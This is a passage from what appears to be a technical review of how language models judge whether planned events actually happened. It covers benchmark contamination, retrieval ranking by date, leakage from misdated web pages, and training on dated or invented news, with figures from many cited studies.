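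Writing questions about recent events solves the problem only for a while. Uddin and colleagues asked two versions of GPT-4 about events of 2023, using three benchmarks meant to stay newer than training data. The version with a December 2023 training cutoff scored 100 to 177% higher than the one with a September 2021 cutoff. The versions may differ in other ways, but the cutoff is the obvious explanation.

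Contamination can raise or lower a model's score on a test of event status. A model that has memorized a cancellation from its training data will get the item right even if it misinterprets the article. A model that has memorized an opening may answer "it opened" even when the reference date is before the opening. This error is temporal leakage, and it doesn't show how the model interpreted the plan.

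Events after the model's cutoff avoid this, but models may doubt the date or deny recent news. Invented events avoid both problems but need care. Fatemi and colleagues warn that replacing real names with generated ones can produce false or absurd statements, and that a model may still recognise the original people from their relationships. They also show Gemini Advanced correctly naming Chelsea's previous coach from a list of dates, then failing on the same list when codes such as "E4" replaced the names. This is only one exchange, but it shows why a score with famous names may not hold for obscure ones.

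A third option is to take a real article and change the outcome, so that the museum opened in one version and the organisers cancelled the opening in the other. Memory can then help with at most one version. Running the questions once without any articles is a useful check on any of these methods. If the model does much better than chance, the test is partly measuring memory or guesswork.

### Lucky guesses from the schedule

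A model can also score well by guessing that every scheduled event took place as planned. When Walat and colleagues deleted the year from questions such as "What prize did Hemingway win in 1954?", the six models kept between 51 and 60% of their right answers. Some of those questions have only one sensible answer even without the year, so answering them wasn't necessarily careless, but the questions were poor tests of whether the models used the date.

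*A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) calls right answers without valid reasoning "spurious guessing". Two mid-sized models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, made the most spurious guesses, averaging 56 and 52 per difficulty level. Checking a model's reasoning by hand would also catch some of these guesses in a test of event status, but it is slow.

Scoring the altered articles in pairs takes less work. A model passes a pair only if it answers correctly for both the version in which the museum opened and the version in which the organisers cancelled. The programs that always give the same answer then score 0%, and a coin toss scores 25%. The model in the worked example would score 63% if its errors were independent (0.7 × 0.9). The items whose right answer is "unknown" also help, since a model that relies on the schedule will get them wrong.

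### Judge models with their own cutoffs

Testers often use another language model to judge whether a summary implies that the museum opened, but the judge may make the same errors that the test is supposed to count. If the museum opened after the judge's training cutoff, the judge may mark a correct report of the opening as an invention. If the judge's training data includes the opening, the judge may accept "the museum has opened" for an item where the tested model was shown only the plan.

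The judge should therefore receive the articles, the reference date and the right answer, so that it doesn't have to work out what is true and only has to say whether the response presents the event as having happened. Walat and colleagues gave their judge a reference answer for each question. They also compared several scoring methods with human judgements and, for each task, used the method that agreed best.

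For event status, that comparison needs to cover realised events and non-occurrences separately, because even a fairly good judge can distort a low error rate. Suppose the judge is wrong about 10% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. If the model reports 60 false occurrences in 200 answers about non-occurrences, the judge catches 54 and wrongly flags 14 of the 140 correct answers, so the measured error rate is 34% instead of 30%. If the model misses 20 occurrences in 200 answers about realised events, the judge catches 18 and wrongly flags 18 of the 180 correct answers, so the measured rate is 18% instead of 10%.

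Direct questions don't need a judge if the model has to choose from a fixed list of answers, but the model may not follow the required format. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, the open model Phi-4 gave a usable answer to only 54% of one set of calendar questions. With explicit format instructions, it gave a usable answer to every question, and its accuracy rose from 28% to 45%. An answer that the scoring program can't read should go in a separate column, because counting it as a missed occurrence would confuse a formatting error with a mistake about whether the event happened.

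### Wording that gives away the answer

If every article written before an event contains "will" and every article written after it has a past-tense verb, a program can pass the test by looking at one word. *From Document Layout to Causal Topology* (2026) similarly criticizes most temporal benchmarks because their explicit dates let models answer by shallow matching. Tan and colleagues also found a shortcut in TempReason. Some questions asked which position a politician held before being a "Member of the 46th Parliament", and a model could answer by changing 46th to 45th. Without supporting text, their trained model got 51.4% of the before-and-after questions about positions exactly right and 0.6% of the others.

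The remedy is to include texts in which the obvious clue is misleading. "The Games were due to begin on Friday" has a past-tense verb but doesn't report that the Games began. A headline such as "Museum opens after long delay" uses the present tense for an event that happened. An article about a successful opening can mention that the organisers cancelled the fireworks. The tester can then train a classifier that only counts words and check it on items it hasn't seen. If it can tell realised events from the rest much better than chance, the answers are still too easy to predict from the wording.

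The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. "Did the museum open as planned?" suggests that something went wrong if it appears only with cancelled events, and "When did the museum open?" suggests that it opened. Even changes that don't hint at the answer can affect the score. Walat and colleagues moved the year from the end of a question to the beginning, and every model's score improved by 0.6 to 4.8%. Each wording should therefore appear equally often with events that were held, postponed, cancelled and pending.

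## Finding out by retrieval whether an event took place

A model whose training ended before an event can learn the outcome only from a newer document. Retrieval can supply one, but the document that best matches a question about an event is often the one that announced it in advance.

Suppose that on 10 September somebody asks about the museum from the previous section, "Did the museum open on 12 June?" The announcement of 3 March contains the words "museum", "open" and "12 June". The report of 5 September that the museum opened the day before may not mention 12 June. Keyword search, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, will probably put the announcement first. Embedding search, which compares lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text, may well do the same. If the organisers had cancelled the opening without announcing it, there might be no later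 article to find, while the announcement would stay online. *Q-TIE* (2026) proposes a way of ranking documents by date because a document on the right topic can badly mislead a model if it comes from the wrong period.

### Cases from the EBU and BBC study

AI assistants that cite news sources make this error. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, in which 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. A companion guide, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the faults into types and gives examples.

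When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked what NATO does, Copilot answered that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a 2023 CBC story, but Sweden joined in 2024. The guide classifies this error as out-of-date information. It is also a missed occurrence, of the kind one would expect when a search returns an article written before the event.

In June 2025, the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne asked Copilot why NASA astronauts were stuck in space. Copilot replied that they "are expected to return to Earth in February" 2025, although they were already back. A reader could tell that something was wrong without a newer article, because February had passed. In a reply to Radio France after the 2024 election, Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as hypothetical.

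Retrieving the right document didn't always lead to a correct answer. In a response to the Swedish-language service of Finland's Yle, ChatGPT identified Francis as the current pope while citing a source that reported his death and named his successor.

All of these are missed occurrences or close to them. The guide's definition also covers the opposite error, such as claiming that the 2028 US election has already happened, but neither of its two examples under that heading shows this error. The study's best-known figure, that 45% of answers had a significant issue, does not measure how often this error occurs, because it includes bad sourcing, altered quotations and much else. The figure of one in five answers with major accuracy problems does not measure it either, because it includes invented details as well as outdated ones (RNZ, 2025).

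### A procedure for checking the outcome

A single search for the user's question is too unreliable, so the following steps require at least three. Ordinary code can do the date arithmetic.

1. **Fix the reference date.** This is the day of the question unless the user names another. Exclude any document that appeared after it.
2. **Find the scheduled date.** Search for the announcement, and store the event's date in full together with the document date. For the museum, these are 12 June and 3 March.
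3. **Compare the scheduled date with the reference date.** If the scheduled date is still ahead, the event is probably still to come. If it has passed, the outcome is open until a document reports it. Continue with the next two steps in both cases, because organisers can cancel an event in advance and a company can complete a merger early.
4. **Search for an outcome.** Use the words a report would use, such as "museum opened" or "first visitors". If the scheduled date has passed, start with documents from that date onwards.
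5. **Search separately for a change of plan.** Use words such as "postponed", "delayed", "cancelled" and "new date", and start from the date of the announcement. The museum's postponement appeared on 1 June, so a search limited to the period after 12 June would miss it. If this search finds a new date, return to step 3 with that date.
6. **Prefer later documents.** A later document should win only if it concerns the same event and its source is in a position to know. Last year's festival and this year's often have the same name.
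7. **Give the model the dates.** Put the reference date at the top of the prompt and the document date beside each passage, and state whether the scheduled date has passed.

If steps 4 and 5 find nothing, the outcome remains unknown, and a later section covers what a model should say in that case. Step 3 alone would have flagged Copilot's answer about the astronauts. The studies below test only parts of this procedure.

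### Ranking documents by date

Some search systems favour newer documents by adding a bonus for recency to the usual similarity score. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation) uses this formula by default:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days ÷ 14)

The bonus halves every 14 days. Suppose that, for the question asked on 10 September, the March announcement has a similarity of 0.9 and the September report 0.7. The announcement is 191 days old, so its bonus is practically zero and it scores 0.63. The report is 5 days old and scores 0.49 for similarity plus a bonus of 0.23, for a total of 0.72, so it ranks first.

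The formula helps the June article about the postponement much less. It is 101 days old and gets a bonus of 0.002, so the March announcement would still outrank it with a similarity only 0.003 higher. With a half-life of 60 days, the June article's bonus would be 0.06 larger than the announcement's. The right half-life therefore depends on how far ahead organisers announce and change their plans, which differs greatly between a press conference and a museum.

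A bonus also can't raise the rank of a document that the first search never returned. In one test, the freshness paper reranked its whole collection because the newest relevant item was often not among the closest matches. The main reason to search separately for an outcome is that nobody can rerank the whole web.

Rewarding documents for being close in time to the question can also fail to favor reports over previews. *FRESCO* (2026), a benchmark for ranking documents that conflict as facts change, describes an earlier method, TempRALM, which gives a document a larger bonus the closer its date is to the question's date, whether before or after. If a developer took 12 June as the question's date, a preview from 11 June and a report from 13 June would get the same bonus, though only the report can show whether the museum opened.

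Leaving the ranking to a language model may not help. *TimelyRAG* (2026) tested several approaches on documents that overlap and change over time. When GPT-4o-mini reranked search results using their text and dates, it scored 0.195 and 0.178 on two measures of retrieval, below the 0.209 and 0.185 of ordinary keyword search with no special treatment of dates. The paper's own method keeps the similarity score and uses a formula to compare the dates of the question and the document. It beat all the practical alternatives.

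### Turning "next Friday" into a date

Retrieval systems often cut articles into short passages and index each one separately, so a passage that mentions "next Friday" or "the 21st" can lose the publication date needed to tell which day is meant. Yasuda and Ishihara (2026), in *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications*, wrote a program called jaROTE that replaces such expressions with full dates before indexing. They tested it with 133 questions about passages from the newspaper *Nikkei*, using BM25, a standard keyword search method.

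| Text in the index | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% | 66.2% |
| Original with the publication date added | 50.4% | 68.4% |
| Dates written out in full | 64.7% | 85.7% |

Adding the publication date to each passage put the right passage first for 4 more questions, and writing out the dates did so for 23 more. The test favours writing out the dates, because every question concerns a date that the article had abbreviated. The gains were also less consistent when the search used embeddings. With the dates written out, four of six embedding models ranked the right passage first more often, one equally often and one less often.

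Converting dates can itself make an upcoming event look like a past one. When an article published on the 20th mentions "the 28th", jaROTE dates it to the previous month unless the words that follow point to the future, such as "scheduled to convene". If it misses that clue, it gives an upcoming event a past date before the model has read anything. Choosing the wrong month for such dates was the program's most frequent error on a second collection, made up of online news. Its F1 score for finding and converting dates was 89 on that collection, compared with 96 on *Nikkei*.

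When Yasuda and Ishihara told GPT-4o which expressions to convert, it got 98.2% right on the online news, compared with 94.3% for the rules. GPT-4o took about three seconds per article, while the rules took 0.02 seconds. For a large archive, one could use rules for most dates and a language model for those that give only a day.

English date phrases can also be ambiguous. In an article from Wednesday 3 June 2026, "next Friday" could mean 5 June or 12 June. The safest course is to store both dates and treat the event's date as passed only after the later one. The original words should be kept with the converted date so that a wrong conversion can be traced.

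### Pages with missing or misleading dates

All of this depends on document dates, which are often unreliable on the web. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known answers and used Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters to search for pages from before each question opened. A language model then rated how much information from after that date each page contained.

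| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Contains major later information | 71% | 81% |
| Gives the answer directly | 41% | 55% |

About a third of the pages contained something from after the filter date. The share was 46% or more for questions from 2021 and 2022 and about 27% for those from 2025, presumably because older pages have had more time to change. The model's ratings exactly matched those of human raters on 76% of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

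The later information got onto the pages in several ways. A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023. A 2016 article was unchanged, but its page had a box of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave its last update as 2020 but stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

If a question has a past reference date, retrieving pages that contain later information is temporal leakage, and it can make a model look far better than it is. El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% every time scores 0.25. A model scored 0.24 with pages free of later information and 0.11 with pages that gave strong hints or the answer.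 Each of the 93 questions in this experiment was chosen because it had a page that revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

Somebody asking about today wants the latest information, so the updates do no harm, but the dates distort the ranking. The missile database would rank lower as a 2017 source, although it contains the outcome. Conversely, if a publisher redesigns its site and every page gets a new "last updated" date, an old preview will look like recent evidence that the event is still to come.

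A retrieval system should date the passage, not just the page. If a page dated 2017 says that a launch took place in 2023, that passage can't be older than 2023. The label set for event status includes a "true as of" date for this reason. If a page is undated, a copy in a web archive proves that the text existed by the day of the copy, but not when it was written.

### Screening pages for later information

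*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) shows how to screen pages when the reference date is in the past. Wang, Wang and Deng tested AI agents on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, such as whether a company would release a product by a certain day. The agents could search only for evidence that people could have read before 1 July.

Half of each list of search results came from an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July, together with Wikipedia articles in their last version before that date. These pages need no screening. The archive's ranking also uses only documents from before 1 July, which avoids a subtler leak that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes, in which a search engine's present-day ranking favours pages that later events made important.

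The other half came from live web search. Wang and colleagues fetched the current version of each page and gave it to a reviewing model with the reference date, the web address, the title and any publication date. The reviewer first removed boxes of recommended stories, so that a new headline would not disqualify an old article. It then classified the remaining text as consistent with having been public before 1 July, containing later information or impossible to date. If the timing was unclear, it could run two searches of its own. The agents received only pages in the first group and none of the search engine's own titles or snippets.

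The reviewer's instructions distinguish anticipated events from events that happened. A forecast or a scheduled event passes if it appeared before the reference date, because a future date alone does not indicate leakage. The reviewer also must not treat the web address of an upcoming activity "as proof it already happened".

The reviewer had no access to the question or its answer. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Agentic Time Machine, a system whose filter has access to the answer. That filter withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome, in effect treating a correct prediction as a report.

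In the runs that used only web search, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. To check its decisions, Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning. It made the same decision for 95.7% of them, and the second review found later information in only 14 pages that the first had passed. This check would miss any mistake that the model makes at both settings. But agents that used only the screened web scored at most 1.5 points higher than agents that used only the archive, on a scale where constant 50% forecasts score 50 and perfect ones score 100, so leakage can't have added much. Screening for all the runs cost about $1,200.

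Adding web search to the news archive helped most with technology, health and culture. Wang and colleagues suggest that questions in these fields are often about whether an announced event goes ahead as planned, and that a news archive may lack the decisive pages, which belong to companies and regulators. The differences within single fields are mostly small enough to be due to chance, but checking the organiser's own site for the outcome takes little effort.

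Even when pages had been properly screened, agents sometimes preferred the wrong page. One question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight, Gaganyaan G1, by 15 September. All eight models put the chance at 40% or less when they had only the archive, but four put it between 50% and 75% when they had only web search. Two of those four relied on a launch window relayed on social media, although the head of the programme had more recently spoken of the end of 2026 or later. There was no launch by the deadline. Although these were forecasts rather than reports of a launch, they show that a model may favour a specific date over a newer statement from somebody in charge.

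### Adding event status to the input

Once the right documents are in the prompt, a system can also label the events in them. Li and colleagues tried this with MAVEN-FACT, their corpus of factuality labels. They picked events that documents presented as uncertain or as not having happened, and had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions about them. Three experts corrected the answers and removed unsuitable questions, leaving 450. In one example, militants deny bombing a bus, and the document mentions claims that the bus company had refused to pay them protection money. The question is whether the bombing occurred because of that refusal, and the correct answer is no.

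| Labels added to the input | Llama 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 83.3% |
| Predicted by a small trained classifier | 86.2% | 94.4% |
| Correct labels from annotators | 88.9% | 97.8% |

For GPT-4, the predicted labels reduced the number of wrong answers from 75 to 25, and correct labels reduced it to 10. The predicted labels helped this much even though they came from an unreliable classifier, which found 60% of the events that certainly did not happen and only 34% of the possible ones across the whole corpus. Either the events in these questions were easier to label than most, or labels of any quality helped by drawing attention to event status. A test with deliberately wrong labels could distinguish between these explanations.

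Li and colleagues wrote the questions to provoke errors, so the gains on ordinary questions would probably be smaller. They also built the questions around events that had not happened or were in doubt, so a model that simply became more sceptical would do better. The experiment can't show whether labels would also lead a model to doubt events that took place. The labels also did not involve the passing of time. For the museum, a useful label would be "planned for 12 June, as of 3 March; date now passed", which combines the status in the text with the comparison in step 3.

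### Missing and rejected evidence

Retrieval often fails to find the article that would settle a question, and models are bad at noticing this. In *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice, using invented news so that no model could know the answers from training. Each question had seven options, including "unanswerable". For some questions, they removed the articles that contained a necessary fact. Other questions contained a false assumption or asked for a detail that no article gave.

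The best of the seven models tested in full, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered 79% of questions that required combining two facts when both were available. When one or both were missing, it chose "unanswerable" only 42% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, tested on a smaller sample, scored 88% and 25%. Both models are old, so current ones may show a larger or smaller gap.

One type of question, close to the museum problem, asks how many days passed between two events, such as the announcement of a public forum and the forum itself. If only the announcement is left, a model could subtract its date from the planned date of the forum and get a plausible number, which would be a false occurrence. When a necessary article was missing, Qwen2.5 chose "unanswerable" for 62% of these questions and GPT-4 Turbo for 58%. These figures are only indirect evidence, because Glockner and colleagues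 don't separate answers based on a planned date from other wrong answers.

Irrelevant articles reduced performance, and the first 20 caused most of the decline. It is therefore better to give a model the few passages that bear on the outcome than everything the searches returned.

The opposite problem occurs when a model is given the decisive article and rejects it. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models had judged these claims false without evidence. Sun and colleagues then supplied correct evidence and asked again. In a separate test on older claims, they gave models false evidence to see whether the models would abandon answers they had got right every time without it.

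| Model | Still called a true new event false, despite correct evidence | Abandoned a consistently right answer for false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |

The errors in the middle column are almost purely missed occurrences. The test left out claims that models accepted without evidence, so Gemini 2.5 Flash would not necessarily reject three quarters of all recent news. Llama 3's 3% is less impressive than it looks, because all the new claims were true and a model that accepted whatever it read would get a perfect score. Llama 3 was also the easiest of the seven to mislead with false evidence.

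A developer can reduce conflicts between retrieved documents and what the model learned in training by comparing the event's date with the model's knowledge cutoff. If the event came after the cutoff, the model should rely on the documents. If it came well before the cutoff, what the model learned about the outcome may be correct, and a disagreement with the documents is a good reason to search again.

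## Training on dated text and on new events

Retrieval gives a model newer documents without changing the model. Developers can also change what a model learns by attaching a date to each training text, leaving out everything published after a certain day, or training the model on reports of new events. Any of these methods might make a model less likely to report an event that didn't happen or miss one that did, but researchers mostly developed them for other purposes, such as helping models recall who held an office or predict share prices. None of their studies measured how often a model reports an anticipated event as having happened, so the evidence is indirect.

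### Learning a text together with its date

If some training articles say that the basketball player LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and others say the Lakers, an ordinary model learns to give each team some probability, although only one was right at any given time. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues call this averaging in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). To address this, they put the year in front of each training text, as in "year: 2018". The model then learns P(y | x, t), the probability of missing words y given the surrounding text x and the year t, instead of P(y | x).

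Training on text labeled with its year should help a model separate anticipated events from events that happened. In texts labeled "year: 2019", the Tokyo Games are usually still to come, and in texts labeled "year: 2021", they have often already opened. A model trained without dates learns a mixture of the two descriptions.

Dhingra and colleagues tested the method on T5, an older family of models that fill in gaps in a text. They trained two versions on the same news articles from 2010 to 2018, one with the year and one without. They also trained a separate model for each year. They then tested the models on facts that change, such as which club a footballer played for in 2012. The scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one.

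| Model | Facts from 2010–2018 | Facts from 2019–2020 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the year | 28.1 | 19.8 | 26.6 |
| With the year | 29.6 | 22.2 | 28.2 |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 27.3 |

Including the year raised the score by 1.6 points overall. It raised the score of the largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, by 2.1 points, but slightly lowered the score of the smallest. The improvement for 2019 and 2020 came from facts that had stayed the same, because no version could predict the changes.

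The paper lists ten questions that only the model with the year got right. In five of them, the other model's answer was out of date. For example, it named Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, as if Jerome Powell had not yet taken over. The other five answers were too early, such as Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, five years before she took office. The outdated answers resemble missed occurrences and the early ones resemble false occurrences, and the year corrected both. But the researchers chose the examples, which all concern jobs and memberships, not plans.

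The prefix gives only the document's date, and Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that articles discuss past and scheduled events. A year is also too coarse to separate many plans from their outcomes. A January 2020 article about that summer's Olympics and the March statement postponing them would both begin "year: 2020". Exact dates would separate the two, but the model would still have to learn that the January article described a plan.

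Dates also reduced the training needed to add new information. When Dhingra and colleagues continued training on an equal mix of 2019 news and older news, the model trained with the year needed 10,000 steps to match one retrained from scratch for 300,000. Its performance on earlier years fell only slightly, and by less than that of the model trained without the year.

Some developers of large models now put labels in front of training texts, but these labels may not include the date. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives content type, language, domain and source as examples of such labels. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from labelling news with its place and source, and suggests adding publication dates as a possible extension.

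### A model that knew the years but answered "Obama"

Even if every training text has a date, the date may not affect the model's answers. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) trained the Temporal Language Model 1 (TLM-1) on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019. They started from an existing model with 400 million parameters and put one of 30 year markers in front of each text. During training, they hid the marker 90% of the time, so the model also learned to guess a text's year from its words. After training, it guessed the year correctly 70% of the time.

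Yet when they gave it a year and the sentence "President ___ made a speech today", its top answer was always Obama, whatever the year. Duderstadt and Helm suspect an imbalance in the training text or the influence of the original model, which had learned without dates. They got better answers by turning the question round with Bayes' rule:

P(name | sentence, year) = P(year | name, sentence) ÷ P(year | sentence) × P(name | sentence)

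The last term is the probability of a name regardless of the year, and Obama dominates it. The method replaces this term with an equal probability for each of the four likeliest names. The term after the division sign is the same for every name, so only the first term can now favour one name over another. For 1995, the method therefore picks the name that makes 1995 most likely as the sentence's date. With this change, each president ranked first for the years he was in office.

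TLM-1 had learned which president served in which years, but its answer to a direct question didn't reflect this. The same could happen with plans. A model might correctly date "the Games will open next summer" to 2019 and still produce that sentence when given the year 2021. Anyone who trains on dated text should therefore test the model's ordinary answers as well as its ability to date documents.

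Hiding the marker so often may have added to the problem, since the model seldom had the year available when filling in words. Duderstadt and Helm think hiding it less would improve direct answers but make the model worse at dating texts. They have no version that writes continuous text. Such a model reads from left to right, so it can't predict a marker at the start from the words that follow. Their tests covered word meanings and social trends but not whether events had taken place.

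### Models whose training stops at a date

A point-in-time model is trained only on text available by a certain date. Economists want such models because they can't properly test whether a model predicts share prices from 2015 news if it was trained on text about 2016. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models on web text in chronological order and saved a copy after each year's text from 2013 to 2024. Their largest model, PIT-4B, has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

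The table compares its 2024 copy with ordinary models. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text, and ARC-Easy has school science questions. The average covers these and four other tests.

| Model | Parameters | BoolQ | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 63.0% | 72.2% | 54.4% | 58.1% |
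| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 66.4% | 62.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 79.0% | 76.0% | 81.8% | 69.2% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 76.8% | 76.0% | 72.1% | 66.1% |

PIT-4B is 11 points behind the Gemma model of the same size and about level with one a quarter as large, so Kelly and colleagues are too generous in concluding that removing later information loses "very little" performance. The BoolQ score is the most worrying for event status, because BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and "Did the museum open?", asked about an article, is such a question. PIT-4B scored barely above the roughly 62% that a program would get by answering yes every time without reading the passage. The date limit may not have caused the gap, since the models also differ in how much text they learned from and how their developers trained them. Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale.

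Larger models with a date limit exist, but they cover older periods. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one with 7.24 billion parameters on text from 1700 to 1913. They also describe another team's 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff, which correctly named who was US president in 1936, presumably because later text had got into its training data. Digitised books often carry notes and catalogue entries that libraries added long after publication, and Luo and colleagues had to filter these out.

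The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the dates on the training texts. For its twelve smaller models, *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the date on which a web crawler copied each page, which rules out anything added later.

Even when documents are dated correctly, a training cutoff removes reports of later outcomes but keeps earlier plans, so a model with a cutoff of December 2019 could still state that the Tokyo Games opened in July 2020. A cutoff also doesn't teach a model to recognise where its knowledge ends. When Yan and colleagues asked their 2024 model about Claude Code, released in February 2025, the model made up an answer. Neither they nor Kelly and colleagues tested how their models interpret plans made before the cutoff.

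Point-in-time models could still be useful in a test of event status, to measure how well a model can do by guessing. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen high-growth quarter above a low-growth one. Random guessing gives 0.5. A model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 on quarters from 2000 to 2024, and 0.60 on those from 2012 onwards, whose outcomes it couldn't have known. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to general associations with dates and eras.

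It is usually much easier to guess whether a scheduled event went ahead than to guess economic growth. A tester could ask the same questions of a newer model and a point-in-time model whose cutoff falls before the planned dates. If the newer model scores no higher, its right answers are poor evidence that it knows the outcomes.

### Teaching a model invented events

Training on reports of recent events is the most direct way to teach a model what has happened. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on invented news to avoid contamination. Its benchmark, ParallelEvents, describes 41 events from 2030 to 2035, including a typhoon, a British general election, an economic crisis and the 2034 World Cup. Annotators checked that the details were consistent, for example that no two disasters hit the same place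 at once.

The SYNAPSE training method has two main stages. In the first, GPT-4.1 writes news articles about the events, and a smaller model learns to predict their text, as in pre-training. In the second, the smaller model is trained on pairs of answers to the same question, to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

| Question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
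|---|---|---|
| About an event the model should now know | The correct answer, with reasoning | An outdated fact, an invented answer or a refusal to answer |
| About an unknown event or detail | An admission that the model doesn't know | A confident invention |

Some rejected answers include the reasoning that no such disaster took place, so the training directly discourages the model from failing to recognize events that happened. In about 40% of the pairs, the preferred answer is to abstain. Zheng and colleagues then add general training examples to preserve the model's other abilities.

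They compared SYNAPSE with two methods that put the new facts in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. The figures are for 542 new facts.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt, average of two methods | 63.3% | 57.7% | 53.7% | 58.3% |
| SYNAPSE | 73.7% | 64.9% | 79.1% | 72.6% |

The difference between the averages is 14.3 points. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 14.23 points and its introduction 14.32, a trivial discrepancy. More seriously, the introduction lists MeLLo among the methods that SYNAPSE beat by this margin. MeLLo belongs to a group of retrieval methods that averaged only 17.09%, so the gap there is far larger. The average gain also depends heavily on Gemma, which improved by 25 points, compared with 10 for Llama and 7 for OLMo.

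SYNAPSE's advantage came mainly from questions about an event's consequences. On questions about a single fact, Llama did better with 32 retrieved facts in the prompt (95.5%) than with SYNAPSE alone (87.5%), and best with SYNAPSE plus ten retrieved facts (98.5%). Whether an event took place is a single fact, so retrieval is the better choice unless a developer can use both. Retrieval is also quicker. SYNAPSE took about 18 hours to prepare training data for 542 facts and another 8 to train, which is too slow for breaking news.

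MeLLo and the related retrieval methods, which look up facts in a network of linked facts, declined to answer 72.53% of the time. Zheng and colleagues say both that the models abstained even when the relevant facts were present and that the methods often failed to retrieve those facts. Abstaining counts as a missed occurrence only if the model had the report of the event, so we can't tell from the 72.53% how often models reject evidence they were given.

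### Invented events as part of the past

A model that learns about 2034 from news reports could also start treating other future events as past. Zheng and colleagues ran a related test, with questions about events and details that are not in the training data. Some of the events are set between 2030 and 2035 and others later, and the right response is always to abstain.

In an experiment with 150 facts, Llama abstained on 82.86% of questions about events it had never encountered before any training. After training on the articles alone, which covered only events that took place, it abstained on 1.43%, which is consistent with one question out of 70. The full method raised abstention again, to either 70% or 82.86% (the paper gives both figures). In the main experiment, with 542 facts, abstention after the full method was slightly higher than before training for Llama, 8 points higher for Gemma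 and 11 points lower for OLMo.

Accuracy alone would have hidden this problem. The version with the highest accuracy on the new events, 89.5%, abstained on only 2.86% of the unanswerable questions. Zheng and colleagues sensibly preferred a version that scored 85.6% but abstained much more often.

This is the closest any of these studies came to measuring false occurrences, because a confident answer about an unknown disaster implies that the disaster happened. But the model had no evidence that these events were planned, and it may be more likely to treat an event as having happened when the plans are real. FIFA has scheduled a World Cup for 2034, and Zheng and colleagues taught the model a result for it, while deliberately keeping known details of scheduled events, such as venues.

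They also trained the model to give December 2035 as its knowledge cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in fine-tuning examples and showed that those years can determine what year a model gives as the present. After SYNAPSE training, a model may therefore treat 2036 as the present and describe the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics as long over. Nobody has tested this, but an easy test would be to ask the model whether those Games have taken place, before and after the training, with and without today's date in the prompt.

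The invented dates do little harm in a benchmark that labels its events as fictional. However, ParallelEvents contains no event that its organisers cancelled. A developer who used the same method on real news would avoid the invented dates but could still teach the model that events generally go ahead. Training data should therefore include postponements, cancellations and pending plans, with preferred answers that give each event's status as of a stated date.

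### Learning when, without learning whether

In *Time-R1*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to work out dates. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The first stage used more than 200,000 *New York Times* articles from 2016 to 2023. The model had to date events, estimate the time between two events, put three events in order and fill in missing dates.

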